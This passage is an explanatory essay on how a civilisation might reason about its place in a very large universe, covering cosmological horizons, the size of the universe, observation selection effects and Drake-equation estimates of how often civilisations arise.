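# Reasoning as one of many civilisations in a very large universe

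## What it means to be one of many civilisations

The universe extends beyond the part that astronomers can see, perhaps without end. If it is big enough, life has begun in a great many places and some of it has built civilisations, most of which will never learn of one another. Human civilisation would then be one of very many. This raises the question of what a civilisation should believe about its place among the others, such as whether most of them are older and whether any are close enough to matter. It also raises the question of what a civilisation should do, given that others in much the same position face much the same choices.

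Work on these questions comes from cosmology, the philosophy of probability and decision theory. Much of the confusion in this work arises because people use the word "universe" for several regions of very different size.

### How far sight and travel extend

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) distinguishes three regions of the universe. Each is a sphere centred on Earth, and its radius is given as a present-day distance, which includes the expansion of space while light was travelling. The *observable universe* is the region from which light has had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang, and its radius is 46.4 billion light years. The *reachable universe* (Ord calls it the affectable universe) is the region that something leaving Earth now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach, and its radius is 16.5 billion light years. The *eventually observable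 universe* includes every place whose light will ever reach Earth, and its radius is 62.9 billion light years.

Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the reachable universe has (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the observable universe's volume. The eventually observable universe has (62.9/46.4)³, or about 2.5 times, the observable universe's volume. Ord estimates that roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, out of 400 billion in the observable universe.

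The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so beyond a certain distance the gap ahead of a ray of light grows faster than the ray can close it. A ray that leaves today will pass only a finite number of galaxies however long it travels, and light from far enough away will never reach us.

The first two radii add up to the third. Light that set out at the Big Bang and passes Earth today has covered 46.4 billion light years and can cover another 16.5 billion, and the third radius is the total distance it can ever cover. As time passes, the distance covered grows and the distance remaining shrinks. Over the next year, about 25 more galaxies will come into view and about 3 will move permanently out of reach. A separate calculation in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives almost the same figures, 46.2 billion light years for the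 distance covered so far and 62.9 billion for the total.

Ord lists some further boundaries, which matter once there are two civilisations to think about and not just one.

| Boundary | Radius (billion light years) | Volume (observable universe = 1) | What it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 8.2 | 0.006 | The furthest place from which a traveller or a reply could still get back to Earth |
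| Reachable universe | 16.5 | 0.045 | The furthest place that anything leaving Earth now could get to |
| Meeting part-way | 33.0 | 0.36 | The furthest place from which travellers setting out now could still meet travellers from Earth |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | 1 | The furthest place whose early light has reached Earth |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | 2.5 | The furthest place whose light will ever reach Earth |
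| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | 5 | The furthest place that a traveller from Earth could ever come to see |

These radii assume travel at almost the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the reachable radius shrinks to a tenth and the matter within it to a thousandth.

### Three populations

Other civilisations fall into three groups: those that could reach us or that we could reach, those we might see but could never reach, and those beyond all contact. Discussions of alien life often ignore these differences by asking only whether anyone else lives in the observable universe. That is the wrong boundary, because more than 95% of the volume inside it is out of reach, while a civilisation outside it today might still affect us one day if it began early enough.

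Reach is symmetrical between civilisations that exist now. If a signal sent from Earth today could get to another civilisation, a signal sent from there today could get to Earth. Astronomers can still see galaxies that are now out of reach, because the light they see left those galaxies long ago. The cosmologist Tamara Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, points out that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already passed the limit of reach. Nobody on Earth will ever see those galaxies as they are today.

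When a civilisation arises therefore matters as much as how far away it is. Consider a galaxy about 31.5 billion light years away, well inside the observable universe. By Ord's figures, only light that left it within 4.1 billion years of the Big Bang will ever reach us. If a civilisation arose there when the universe was 3 billion years old, astronomers on Earth could in principle see its works. If it arose at 10 billion years, they never could. But because the galaxy is less than 33 billion light years away, travellers from that civilisation and from Earth might still meet in between. Ord argues that we could be sure humanity would never have anything to do with anyone else only if we were alone in the whole ultimately observable universe, which has five times the volume of the observable universe.

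Civilisations beyond all contact with ours can still be relevant to our reasoning in two ways, even though neither can affect the other. They are observers, so they bear on how typical we should take ourselves to be. On some theories of rational choice, it also matters that distant agents may reason as we do, because our decisions would then be evidence about theirs.

### How firm the limits are

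All these sizes assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration, stays constant. Physicists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, and constant density means *w* = −1. Ord shows that only finitely many galaxies are ever reachable even if *w* is somewhat higher, because the expansion keeps accelerating for any fixed *w* between −1 and −1/3. If *w* stayed above −1/3, there would be no such limit, and a traveller could in time pass any number of galaxies. But the traveller's civilisation would run into others on every side and would not have those galaxies to itself.

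Cosmologists are arguing about this assumption. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, has found signs that dark energy is weakening. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) puts the preference for changing dark energy at 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue is combined with the survey. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large roughly once in 400 to once in 2,000 tries. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of data from the South Pole Telescope, finds that the preference falls below 3 standard deviations with two of three supernova catalogues. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is convinced by the DESI result, while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data.

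Suppose the result is right. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) uses a fitted model in which *w* equals *a* − 1.7, where *a* is the scale of the universe relative to today. In this model *w* is −0.7 now, would pass −1/3 once distances had grown by about another 37%, and would then keep rising. Taken literally, this removes the limit on reach. But the formula is a straight line fitted to the past, and *DESI Dark Secrets* itself treats its far-future behaviour as odd and looks for physical models that avoid it. Evidence that dark energy has weakened gives much less support to the claim that it will keep weakening in just this way. The figures for constant dark energy are still the sensible ones to use, though it would be rash to treat them as settled.

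### Three senses of "first"

A claim that humanity is first, or early, can mean that humanity was the first civilisation to arise in some region, that it will be the first to expand through that region, or that it was the first to arise anywhere.

A civilisation can arise late and still be the first in its region to expand. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* counts civilisations at about our own level separately from those that go on to spread through space at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. The economist Robin Hanson calls the expanding ones "grabby". In one of the report's simulated worlds, about 2.5% of civilisations become grabby. Suppose that each does so independently at that rate. Then the chance that none of the first nineteen civilisations in a region becomes grabby is 0.975¹⁹, or about 62%, in which case the twentieth could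 still be the first to expand. For most practical purposes expansion is what matters, since only an expanding civilisation takes up places that others might have used.

If the universe is large enough, our civilisation is very unlikely to be the first anywhere. If space is divided into regions the size of the reachable universe, and each has only a one-in-a-billion chance of having produced a civilisation older than ours, the chance that none of ten billion such regions has done so is about 1 in 22,000. In an infinite universe that chance is zero, however small the chance for each region, provided it is above zero. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin interpret modern cosmology as implying that every history with a nonzero probability takes place in infinitely many regions, so that infinitely many civilisations are exactly like our own. Histories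 with earlier civilisations also occur infinitely often. There may not even be a first civilisation, because infinitely many starting dates can get ever closer to the earliest possible date without any of them being the earliest.

The idea also has a problem with time, because saying which of two far-separated civilisations came first requires a clock that covers both places. Cosmologists use the time since the Big Bang as measured by observers who move only with the expansion, but Davis stresses that this is a convenient choice and that relativity defines no unique "now" across the universe. The problem matters much less within a region where civilisations could meet, because if two of them head for the same galaxy, everyone will agree on which arrived first.

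A claim that we are the first civilisation needs to specify a region to be useful. People usually choose the observable universe, but this is often a poor choice, because being alone in it would mean only that we could not detect anyone else from Earth at present. The reachable universe is more relevant to deciding what to do with distant galaxies.

### Learning from evidence

None of these questions has an answer that anyone can look up, so the reasoning has to run on probabilities. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One starts with a *prior*, the credence in a hypothesis before some piece of evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them to give the new credence:

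P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E) is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

Suppose two hypotheses about Earth-like planets each have a prior of 0.5. On *Common*, one in 10 gives rise to intelligent life; on *Rare*, one in 1,000 does. Astronomers pick an Earth-like planet at random, examine it closely and find intelligent life. The likelihoods of this finding are 0.1 and 0.001, so the credence in *Common* rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.0005), or about 99%.

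We can't simply run the same calculation for Earth, where intelligent life also arose, because nobody picked Earth at random. *The Parable of The Foolish Ichthyologist* (2005) quotes a 1939 passage in which the physicist Arthur Eddington imagines an ichthyologist casting a net that cannot hold anything under two inches long. After looking over the catch, the ichthyologist announces that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Eddington was making a point about what physics can claim to know. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the net to show that what we can infer from a catch depends on what the net could have caught.

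An *observation selection effect* is a bias that arises because every observation needs an observer. No civilisation finds that its home planet failed to produce one. On Bostrom's analysis, the evidence "intelligent life arose on our planet" has a likelihood of 1 under both *Common* and *Rare*, provided that the universe is big enough for life to have arisen somewhere either way, so the credence in *Common* stays at 50%. Even if every civilisation could report by telepathy whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet, all would answer yes, and nobody would learn anything about how common such planets are.

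The proviso about size matters. Suppose the universe is small and under *Rare* there is only a 10% chance of intelligent life arising anywhere in it. Then our existence counts against *Rare*, and the credence in *Common* rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), about 91%. In an infinite universe this effect disappears.

Unlike Bostrom, some philosophers hold that the evidence to explain is that life arose on *this* planet in particular, which is a hundred times more probable under *Common* than under *Rare*. On that reading, the answer is 99% again. Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers agree one should update on all of one's evidence, including how it was collected, but disagree on how to do so.

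### The order of reasoning

The first question is how large the universe is, because the later questions depend on how many chances life has had. This is a question for physics, but the cosmologist George Ellis argues in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* that horizons limit what observation can establish about the shape of the universe on the largest scales, so any answer relies partly on theory. The second question is how many planets there are and how often one of them produces a civilisation. This is a question for astronomy and biology, and measurement could in principle answer it.

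The third step, asking what one's own existence is evidence of, is philosophical, and the rule used to answer it can overturn the result. Center on Long-Term Risk applied rival rules to the same priors and observations. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers share one's situation, it was almost certain that many expanding civilisations will arise within humanity's future reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, which treats one as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, the report gave about 85% confidence that there are none, although that figure depends heavily on whether planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life.

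The next step is to decide how to count civilisations. If there are infinitely many, the fraction that are early, or that resemble ours, depends on the order in which one counts them, so one needs a rule for ordering them. Physicists and philosophers both work on this problem, which *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) describes as unsolved. Only after choosing a rule can one estimate a civilisation's place in the order of arrival. These estimates use physical models of star formation and the speed of expansion, but they also depend on the rule the reasoner adopted for learning from existence. The last step is to decide how to act, which is a matter for decision theory and ethics. Two people might agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether the decisions of someone forever out of reach give them any reason to act.

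## Estimating how large the world is

Astronomers see no sign that the universe stops at the edge of the observable region. According to Max Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003), matter looks more evenly spread when averaged over larger volumes, and at the scale of the whole observable region its density varies by only about one part in 100,000. The edge is only the limit of what we can see, so there is almost certainly more of the same beyond it. How much more is harder to estimate, and the amount that matters depends on what one wants to conclude.

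### A size to aim for

Suppose that the observable universe holds 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets and that each has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of producing a civilisation. The first number is in line with Tegmark's guess of at least 10²⁰ habitable planets, and the second is deliberately pessimistic. The expected number of civilisations per observable-universe volume is then 5 × 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 5 × 10⁻²⁰, or one per 2 × 10¹⁹ such volumes.

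If the rest of the universe contains *N* of these volumes and planets are independent of one another, the chance of at least one other civilisation is 1 − e^(−*N* × 5 × 10⁻²⁰).

| Size (observable-universe volumes) | Other civilisations expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 63% |
| 10²¹ | 50 | All but certain |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | 1 |

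Even a chance as low as 10⁻⁴⁰ per planet therefore makes it nearly certain that another civilisation exists somewhere, if the universe is big enough, but it doesn't make one likely nearby. A sphere expected to contain one civilisation would have a radius of about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ light years, roughly eight million times as far as anything leaving Earth now could reach. If the chance per planet were 10⁻¹⁵ in a universe of the same size, the observable region alone would hold about 500,000 civilisations. Knowing that the universe is large therefore doesn't help us estimate how many civilisations are nearby.

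For the bleak case, then, the target is about 10²⁰ observable volumes. A still smaller chance per planet would raise it.

### Four levels

A great extent of space is only one way for the world to be large. Tegmark sorts the proposals into four levels.

| Level | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| I | Regions of our own space beyond the horizon, with the same laws and different arrangements of matter | Space is infinite, and matter fills it randomly and fairly evenly |
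| II | Other regions where inflation has ended, perhaps with different physical constants | Inflation of a kind that never ends everywhere |
| III | Other branches of the quantum state | Quantum mechanics holds without exception, so measurement never collapses the state |
| IV | Worlds with different fundamental equations | Every mathematical structure exists physically |

Tegmark calls Level I uncontroversial. That is fair for the claim that space continues well past the horizon, but too strong for the claim that space is infinite. Level IV is a philosophical thesis, and no measurement of size is evidence for or against it.

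### What curvature measurements bound

General relativity allows space to be curved. Positively curved, or *closed*, space is the three-dimensional counterpart of a sphere's surface and has a finite volume. Flat space and negatively curved, or *open*, space are infinite in their simplest forms. Cosmologists describe the curvature with a parameter Ω_K, which is zero for flat space and otherwise has the opposite sign to the curvature, so it is positive for open space and negative for closed space.

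The newest measurements put the curvature of space very close to zero. Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino (2026), in *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies*, combine the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) with the DESI galaxy survey and supernovae. With constant dark energy they find Ω_K = 0.0024 ± 0.0011, which is 2.2 standard deviations from flat, on the open side. If they let dark energy change over time, the estimate drops to 0.0011 ± 0.0013 or 0.0008 ± 0.0013, depending on the supernova catalogue. They infer that the lean towards open space comes at least partly from assuming constant dark energy. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) also finds a mild lean towards open space without assuming any model of dark energy, so this assumption may not be the whole explanation.

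Estimates of the curvature have differed in sign. Data from *Planck*, a European satellite that mapped the microwave background, at first favoured closed space by more than 3 standard deviations, but this preference weakened when researchers reprocessed the data. *SPT-3G D1* uses the microwave background without galaxy surveys and gets −0.0048 ± 0.0048, slightly closed but consistent with flat. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a 2.4 standard deviation preference for open space, which falls below 2 with a different treatment of the *Planck* data. None of these results is good evidence for curvature in either direction.

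Even so, *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* explains that such limits imply a minimum size. A closed universe has a radius of curvature *R* = (*c*/*H*₀) ÷ √|Ω_K|, where *c*/*H*₀, the speed of light divided by today's expansion rate, is about 14.4 billion light years. Its total volume is 2π²*R*³. If Ω_K is −0.0018, about two standard deviations below the lowest estimate by Giarè and colleagues, then *R* is about 340 billion light years and the universe has about 1,800 times the volume of the observable part.

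Better instruments will not bring this bound close to the target. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009), in *How flat can you get?*, calculate that nobody could establish the geometry of space if |Ω_K| were below about 10⁻⁴, because local density fluctuations produce small curvatures of their own. A closed universe at that limit would contain about 140,000 observable volumes. One containing 2 × 10¹⁹ would have |Ω_K| of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too small to measure. Curvature measurements could in principle show that the world is fairly small, but never that it is large enough for the bleak case.

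### Flat space that closes on itself

The minimum of 1,800 volumes also assumes that space has the simplest possible shape. Flat space can be finite. In a *three-torus*, whatever leaves through one face of a box comes back in through the opposite face, so the volume is finite although the geometry is flat everywhere. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) count 18 topologies, or ways of joining up, for flat space. They say it is a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature could settle which one is ours. Einstein's equations give little help either, because they relate curvature to matter locally and don't determine the overall shape.

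Astronomers can test directly whether space closes on itself within the range of our telescopes. If it did, light from the same part of the early universe would reach Earth from two directions, and the microwave background would contain pairs of circles with matching patterns of hot and cold. Searches have found no such pairs. According to Copi and colleagues, the shortest route around the universe that passes through Earth must therefore be at least 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which the background light comes. A cubic torus that only just passed this test would have less than twice the volume of the observable universe, so observation alone does not show that the universe is much larger than the part we can see. The test also covers only routes through Earth, and in some flat spaces a route elsewhere could be six times shorter.

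*The Universe Originating from an Empty Planck-Size Torus* (2026) models a finite universe that fits the limits. In its main example, the universe is now 1.3 × 10²⁷ metres across, or about 137 billion light years. If all three sides are equal, its volume is about six times that of the observable universe. Finite shapes are a reasonable choice, since Copi and colleagues think it very plausible, given current ideas in quantum gravity, that the universe began with a topology other than the simplest. But a universe that began finite could have grown enormously since.

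### Inflation

*Inflation* is a hypothetical burst of extremely fast expansion in the universe's first fraction of a second. It would explain why space is so nearly flat, since stretching reduces curvature, as blowing up a balloon flattens its surface. It would also explain why the early universe was so even. Hincks (2024), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, notes that the microwave background comes from about 10,000 regions whose densities match to one part in 100,000, even though they could never have been in contact without inflation. With inflation, they all came from one tiny patch that had time to even out.

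Physicists measure inflation in *e-folds*. Each e-fold multiplies lengths by e, about 2.7, and volumes by e³, about 20. Suppose that inflation had lasted just long enough to stretch a smooth patch to the size of the observable universe. Another fifteen e-folds would have multiplied the patch's volume by e⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, which is more than enough for one expected civilisation in the bleak case. Nothing links how long inflation lasted to how far humans can see, so it would be a coincidence if inflation had stopped just there. Copi and colleagues make the same point about topology. For the universe to close on itself at a scale we could detect, inflation must have lasted neither too long nor too briefly. This is the strongest argument for a large world, and it doesn't depend on anything being infinite.

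In many models, inflation goes on forever somewhere. A field called the *inflaton* drives the expansion and rolls towards a value at which inflation stops. In rare places, quantum noise pushes the field back, so those places keep inflating after their surroundings have stopped. Whether inflation eventually ends everywhere depends on how fast the inflating fraction of space shrinks compared with how fast volume grows. Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025), in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*, show that after *N* e-folds this fraction falls roughly as e^(−λ*N*), where λ depends on the model. Volume grows as e^(3*N*), so the inflating volume changes as e^((3−λ)*N*). Inflation is *eternal* if λ is 3 or less, which means that at least about a twentieth of the inflating space keeps inflating through each e-fold.

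Other models begin with a *false vacuum*, an unstable high-energy state that decays at random, like a radioactive atom. Knobe and colleagues explain that in practically all models the remaining false vacuum grows faster than it decays, so new pockets of ordinary space keep forming. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) reports that most inflation theorists accept eternal inflation, some reluctantly. Critics doubt the calculations of how quantum noise affects spacetime, but according to the review, this doubt applies to the version with a rolling field, not the false-vacuum version.

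Eternal inflation is also the usual physical argument for infinite space. Inside a pocket, it is natural to measure time from the end of inflation there. The places where the same time has passed then form an infinite space, even if the whole universe is finite at every moment on an outside clock. Ellis and Stoeger (2010), in *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation*, object that this result assumes a pocket that starts at a single point. A real pocket starts with some width, and they calculate that events in the starting region then take an infinite time to affect the whole of that space. On their view, the pocket grows forever but is never infinite. The dispute is partly about what exists, because Ellis and Stoeger hold that the future does not exist yet. Someone who counts all of spacetime, including the future, can accept their calculation and still expect infinitely many civilisations.

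Inflation itself is not certain. It should have produced gravitational waves, and Giarè and colleagues find no evidence of them, although many models predict waves too weak to have shown up yet. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (Shimon, 2026) lists further difficulties, including that many models need special starting conditions and that inflation cannot extend infinitely far into the past. But the world could still be large without inflation. Shimon's alternative explains the flatness and evenness of the observable universe by supposing that it is a tiny patch of something much larger and older.

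### The string landscape and Everett's branches

String theory is an unconfirmed attempt to unite gravity with quantum mechanics. It seems to allow an immense number of values for the constants of nature, a range physicists call the *landscape*. If inflation is eternal, bubbles with different values keep forming, and together they make up Tegmark's Level II multiverse.

The best argument for this picture concerns dark energy. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the density of dark energy were much more than 10⁻¹¹⁸ of the Planck density, the natural scale in quantum gravity. Astronomers later measured a value not far below that limit. Janssen explains that we should expect this if the constants vary between bubbles and observers live only where galaxies form. This is an impressive use of an observation selection effect, but it requires a way to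 determine which bubbles are typical, and physicists have not agreed on one. Janssen also cautions that the multiverse is not a rigorous consequence of string theory. This route to a large world is much weaker than inflation alone, and it adds fewer civilisations than one might expect, because dark energy in a typical bubble would be too dense for life.

The physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics gives a large world without any extra space. On this view, the world branches when a measurement is made, and each possible outcome happens in some branch. If there was any quantum chance of a second civilisation arising in our galaxy, then in some branch one did. How much weight this deserves depends entirely on how one interprets quantum mechanics, and Janssen notes that no experiment can decide between the interpretations, because they make identical predictions. In Tegmark's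 view, Everett's branches add no qualitatively new kinds of history for anyone who already accepts an infinite Level I.

### The argument for duplicates

In 1979 George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit argued that an infinite and roughly uniform universe should contain regions whose histories closely resemble ours. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin extended the argument to regions whose histories are exactly the same as ours, and Knobe and colleagues later set out the argument for philosophers.

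The argument assumes that space contains infinitely many regions the size of ours, and that only finitely many distinguishable histories can take place in any one of them. It also assumes that the starting conditions are random, so that every history the laws of physics allow has a nonzero chance of occurring in each region, independently of what happens in distant ones. If so, then with probability 1, every allowed history, including ours, occurs infinitely often.

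The second premise is the surprising one, because it seems that one could move a chair by a centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter and so on without end. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) uses this example to explain that quantum mechanics sets a limit, since alternatives that differ too finely are no longer distinct. Garriga and Vilenkin estimate the number of possible histories by dividing the past of the observable universe into about 10²⁴⁴ cells of space and time, the smallest that could make sense, and allowing each cell a limited number of values. That gives at most about e^(10²⁴⁴) histories. They also argue separately from the widely held conjecture that a finite region can have only a finite entropy, and so a finite number of independent quantum states.

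Tegmark estimates how far away the copies would be. A region the size of the observable universe, at temperatures below 10⁸ kelvin, has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons. Each of these places is either full or empty, so there are 2^(10¹¹⁵) possible arrangements, and one would have to search about that many regions to find a match. The nearest copy of our whole region should then be about 10^(10¹¹⁵) metres away. (The number is so large that converting it to light years makes no visible difference.) The nearest copy of you should be about 10^(10²⁹) metres away, and probably closer, because evolution is far more likely to produce people than random arrangement of particles is.

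Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, criticise both versions. Ellis and Brundrit used classical physics, in which the number of possible histories is infinite. Soler Gil and Alfonseca argue that the histories close to ours then fill only a finite part of an infinite space of possibilities, so the chance of a near-copy is zero. But this assumes that equal volumes of an infinite space are equally likely, which no probability distribution allows. Their criticism of Garriga and Vilenkin is better. The number of histories is finite only if all states of extreme density, such as those inside black holes, are counted as one, and every region passed through such a state at the Big Bang. Garriga and Vilenkin had already answered that no observer could tell those states apart. That answer is enough for copies of civilisations, though not for copies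 of everything, and Garriga and Vilenkin say that their argument falls far short of a rigorous proof.

A universe has to be far larger to contain a copy of someone on Earth than to contain other civilisations. A finite universe 10¹⁰⁰⁰ metres across would contain vast numbers of civilisations even in the bleak case, but almost certainly no such copy.

### Whether this is science

Ellis argues in *Dark matter and dark energy proposals* (2008) that multiverse proposals are good philosophy, informed by evidence, but fall outside science because nobody can test them. He adds in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* that we couldn't prove there are infinitely many regions even if we could see all of them, because counting them would take forever.

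Tegmark (2009), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, replies that parallel universes are a prediction of certain theories rather than a theory themselves, and that those theories can be tested by their other predictions. Knobe and colleagues likewise hold that when evidence from the observable region supports a theory, it also supports what the theory implies about other regions. Cosmologists already reason this way. Tegmark points out that when they reject a model of curved space at 99.9% confidence, they mean that fewer than one region in a thousand would look like ours if the model were true.

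The reply works for the claim that there is much more space beyond the horizon, because that claim follows from theories that have passed many tests. Ellis has a stronger case about infinity. No finite set of observations could distinguish an infinite universe from a sufficiently large finite one, so belief in an infinite universe has to rest on theory and simplicity. Whether a claim counts as science is a separate question from how likely it is to be true.

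### Holding a spread of credence

Since no route is conclusive, it makes sense to divide one's credence among sizes. Vardanyan and colleagues, for example, compared flat, open and closed models and found a probability of between 67% and 98% that space is infinite, depending on the priors. The flat and open models are infinite, so someone who split credence evenly among the three would start at 67%, and at the low end the data hardly changed that. The calculation also leaves out flat and open spaces that close on themselves and are therefore finite. Giving those a 10% chance would lower the 98% to about 88%.

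Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a 10% probability to a universe of fewer than 10¹⁹ observable volumes, 35% to a finite one of more than 10²¹, and 55% to an infinite one. If the chance of a civilisation arising is 10⁻⁴⁰ per planet, this person should be about 90% confident that other civilisations exist. If they also give 80% to the other two premises of the duplication argument both being true, they should be only about 44% confident that infinite space contains copies of them, plus a little for finite universes big enough to contain one.

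These credences should come from physics alone. Monton (2004) argues in *Life is Evidence for an Infinite Universe* that our existence favours an infinite universe, and the self-indication assumption also favours worlds with more observers. Anyone who accepts such an argument should apply it in a separate step, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The common mistake is to go from "probably large" to "certainly infinite". In the example, this would raise 55% to 100% and discard every finite case, including those with many civilisations but no copies, where one can count civilisations in the ordinary way. No later evidence could then reduce the belief, because Bayes' rule can never lower a credence of 1.

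## Estimating how often civilisations arise

The chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ per planet in the last section was a deliberately bleak assumption. Replacing it with an estimate is difficult, because we know of only one planet that has produced a civilisation. Most attempts start from the Drake equation. As Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Search for Technosignatures*, its purpose was to give structure to a 1961 meeting at Green Bank:

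N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect at any one time. R is the number of stars that form there each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life, and a fraction f_c of the intelligent species become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable.

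The first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to give the rate at which civilisations arise, and only L concerns their survival. Multiplying this rate by the age of the galaxy instead of by L gives the number of civilisations that have ever arisen in the galaxy. Multiplying a figure per galaxy by Ord's counts of the galaxies in the observable and reachable universes gives a figure for each region.

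### Why best guesses mislead

People who use the equation generally put in one best guess for each factor. The answer is often large, which seems to conflict with the absence of any sign of other civilisations. This conflict is called the *Fermi paradox*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating the guesses as certain.

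Suppose a galaxy has 10 billion habitable planets, and someone with no idea how often such planets produce civilisations gives each of four possibilities a credence of 25%.

| Chance per planet | Civilisations expected in the galaxy | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | Practically 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | Practically 1 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | Practically 1 |

The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is about 2,500, yet the probability that there are none is about 75%. The mean is large only because of the top row, so we can't use it to judge whether an empty galaxy should surprise us. The probability of none also depends on the size of the region. Across the 5 × 10²⁰ planets assumed earlier for the observable universe, every row but the last yields at least 500 civilisations, so the probability of none falls to 25%.

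Sandberg and colleagues give a similar example with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes the chance of an empty galaxy about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random from their ranges instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

For their real estimate, they first repeatedly drew each factor at random from published guesses and multiplied the draws. They then substituted their own ranges, which span a factor of 1,000 for f_i and 100 million for L. For the rate at which life begins, they used a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Finally, they updated the estimate to account for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. They treat N below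 1 as meaning that we are alone in the galaxy, and N below 10⁻¹⁰ as meaning we are alone in the observable universe.

| Basis of the estimate | Mean N | Median N | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| The same, after finding no civilisation around 1,000 stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
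| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

The high figures in the last row depend on a model in which civilisations spread and their settlements last. More generally, the percentages reflect how little Sandberg and colleagues think anyone knows about the origin of life. Their bell curve alone puts about a third of its weight on rates below 10⁻²⁰ per planet. They defend this width by pointing out that the time needed to find a working molecule at random grows exponentially with its length, so even modest uncertainty about the length makes the rate enormously uncertain. Anyone who thinks the curve is too wide needs a reason to set a lower limit on the rate. The basic point about averages doesn't depend on the curve's width.

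In their analysis, the failure to detect other civilisations lowers the median estimate of f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life starts, by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation used. It lowers the median estimate of L, the time for which civilisations remain detectable, by a factor of 2 at most. The failure to detect anyone is therefore much stronger evidence that life rarely starts than that civilisations are short-lived.

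Radio surveys set a firmer limit on how common one very conspicuous kind of civilisation can be. Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, finds that there is fewer than one population of radio transmitters on the scale of a whole galaxy's energy output per 10¹⁷ stars, or about one per million large galaxies. Quieter civilisations could be far more common.

### Steps that need luck

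Another approach uses the timing of events on Earth. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took as long to appear here as the Sun will last, to within a factor of about two. Biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other, so it would be a coincidence if intelligent life typically took that long to evolve. If it typically evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than a star lasts. If so, most planets never produce observers, and the rare ones that do tend to produce them late.

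The delay would come from *hard steps*. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that depend on chance, and that would be sure to happen eventually but are improbable in the time available. Suppose that each step happens at a constant rate λ once the previous one is complete, and that its expected waiting time, 1/λ, is much longer than the time *T* for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that a single step happens by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very nearly λ*t*. With *n* steps, one multiplies *n* such terms together. The steps must also happen in the right order, and only one in *n*! of the possible orders is right. So:

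P(all *n* steps by time *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λ*ₙ* × *t*ⁿ ÷ *n*!

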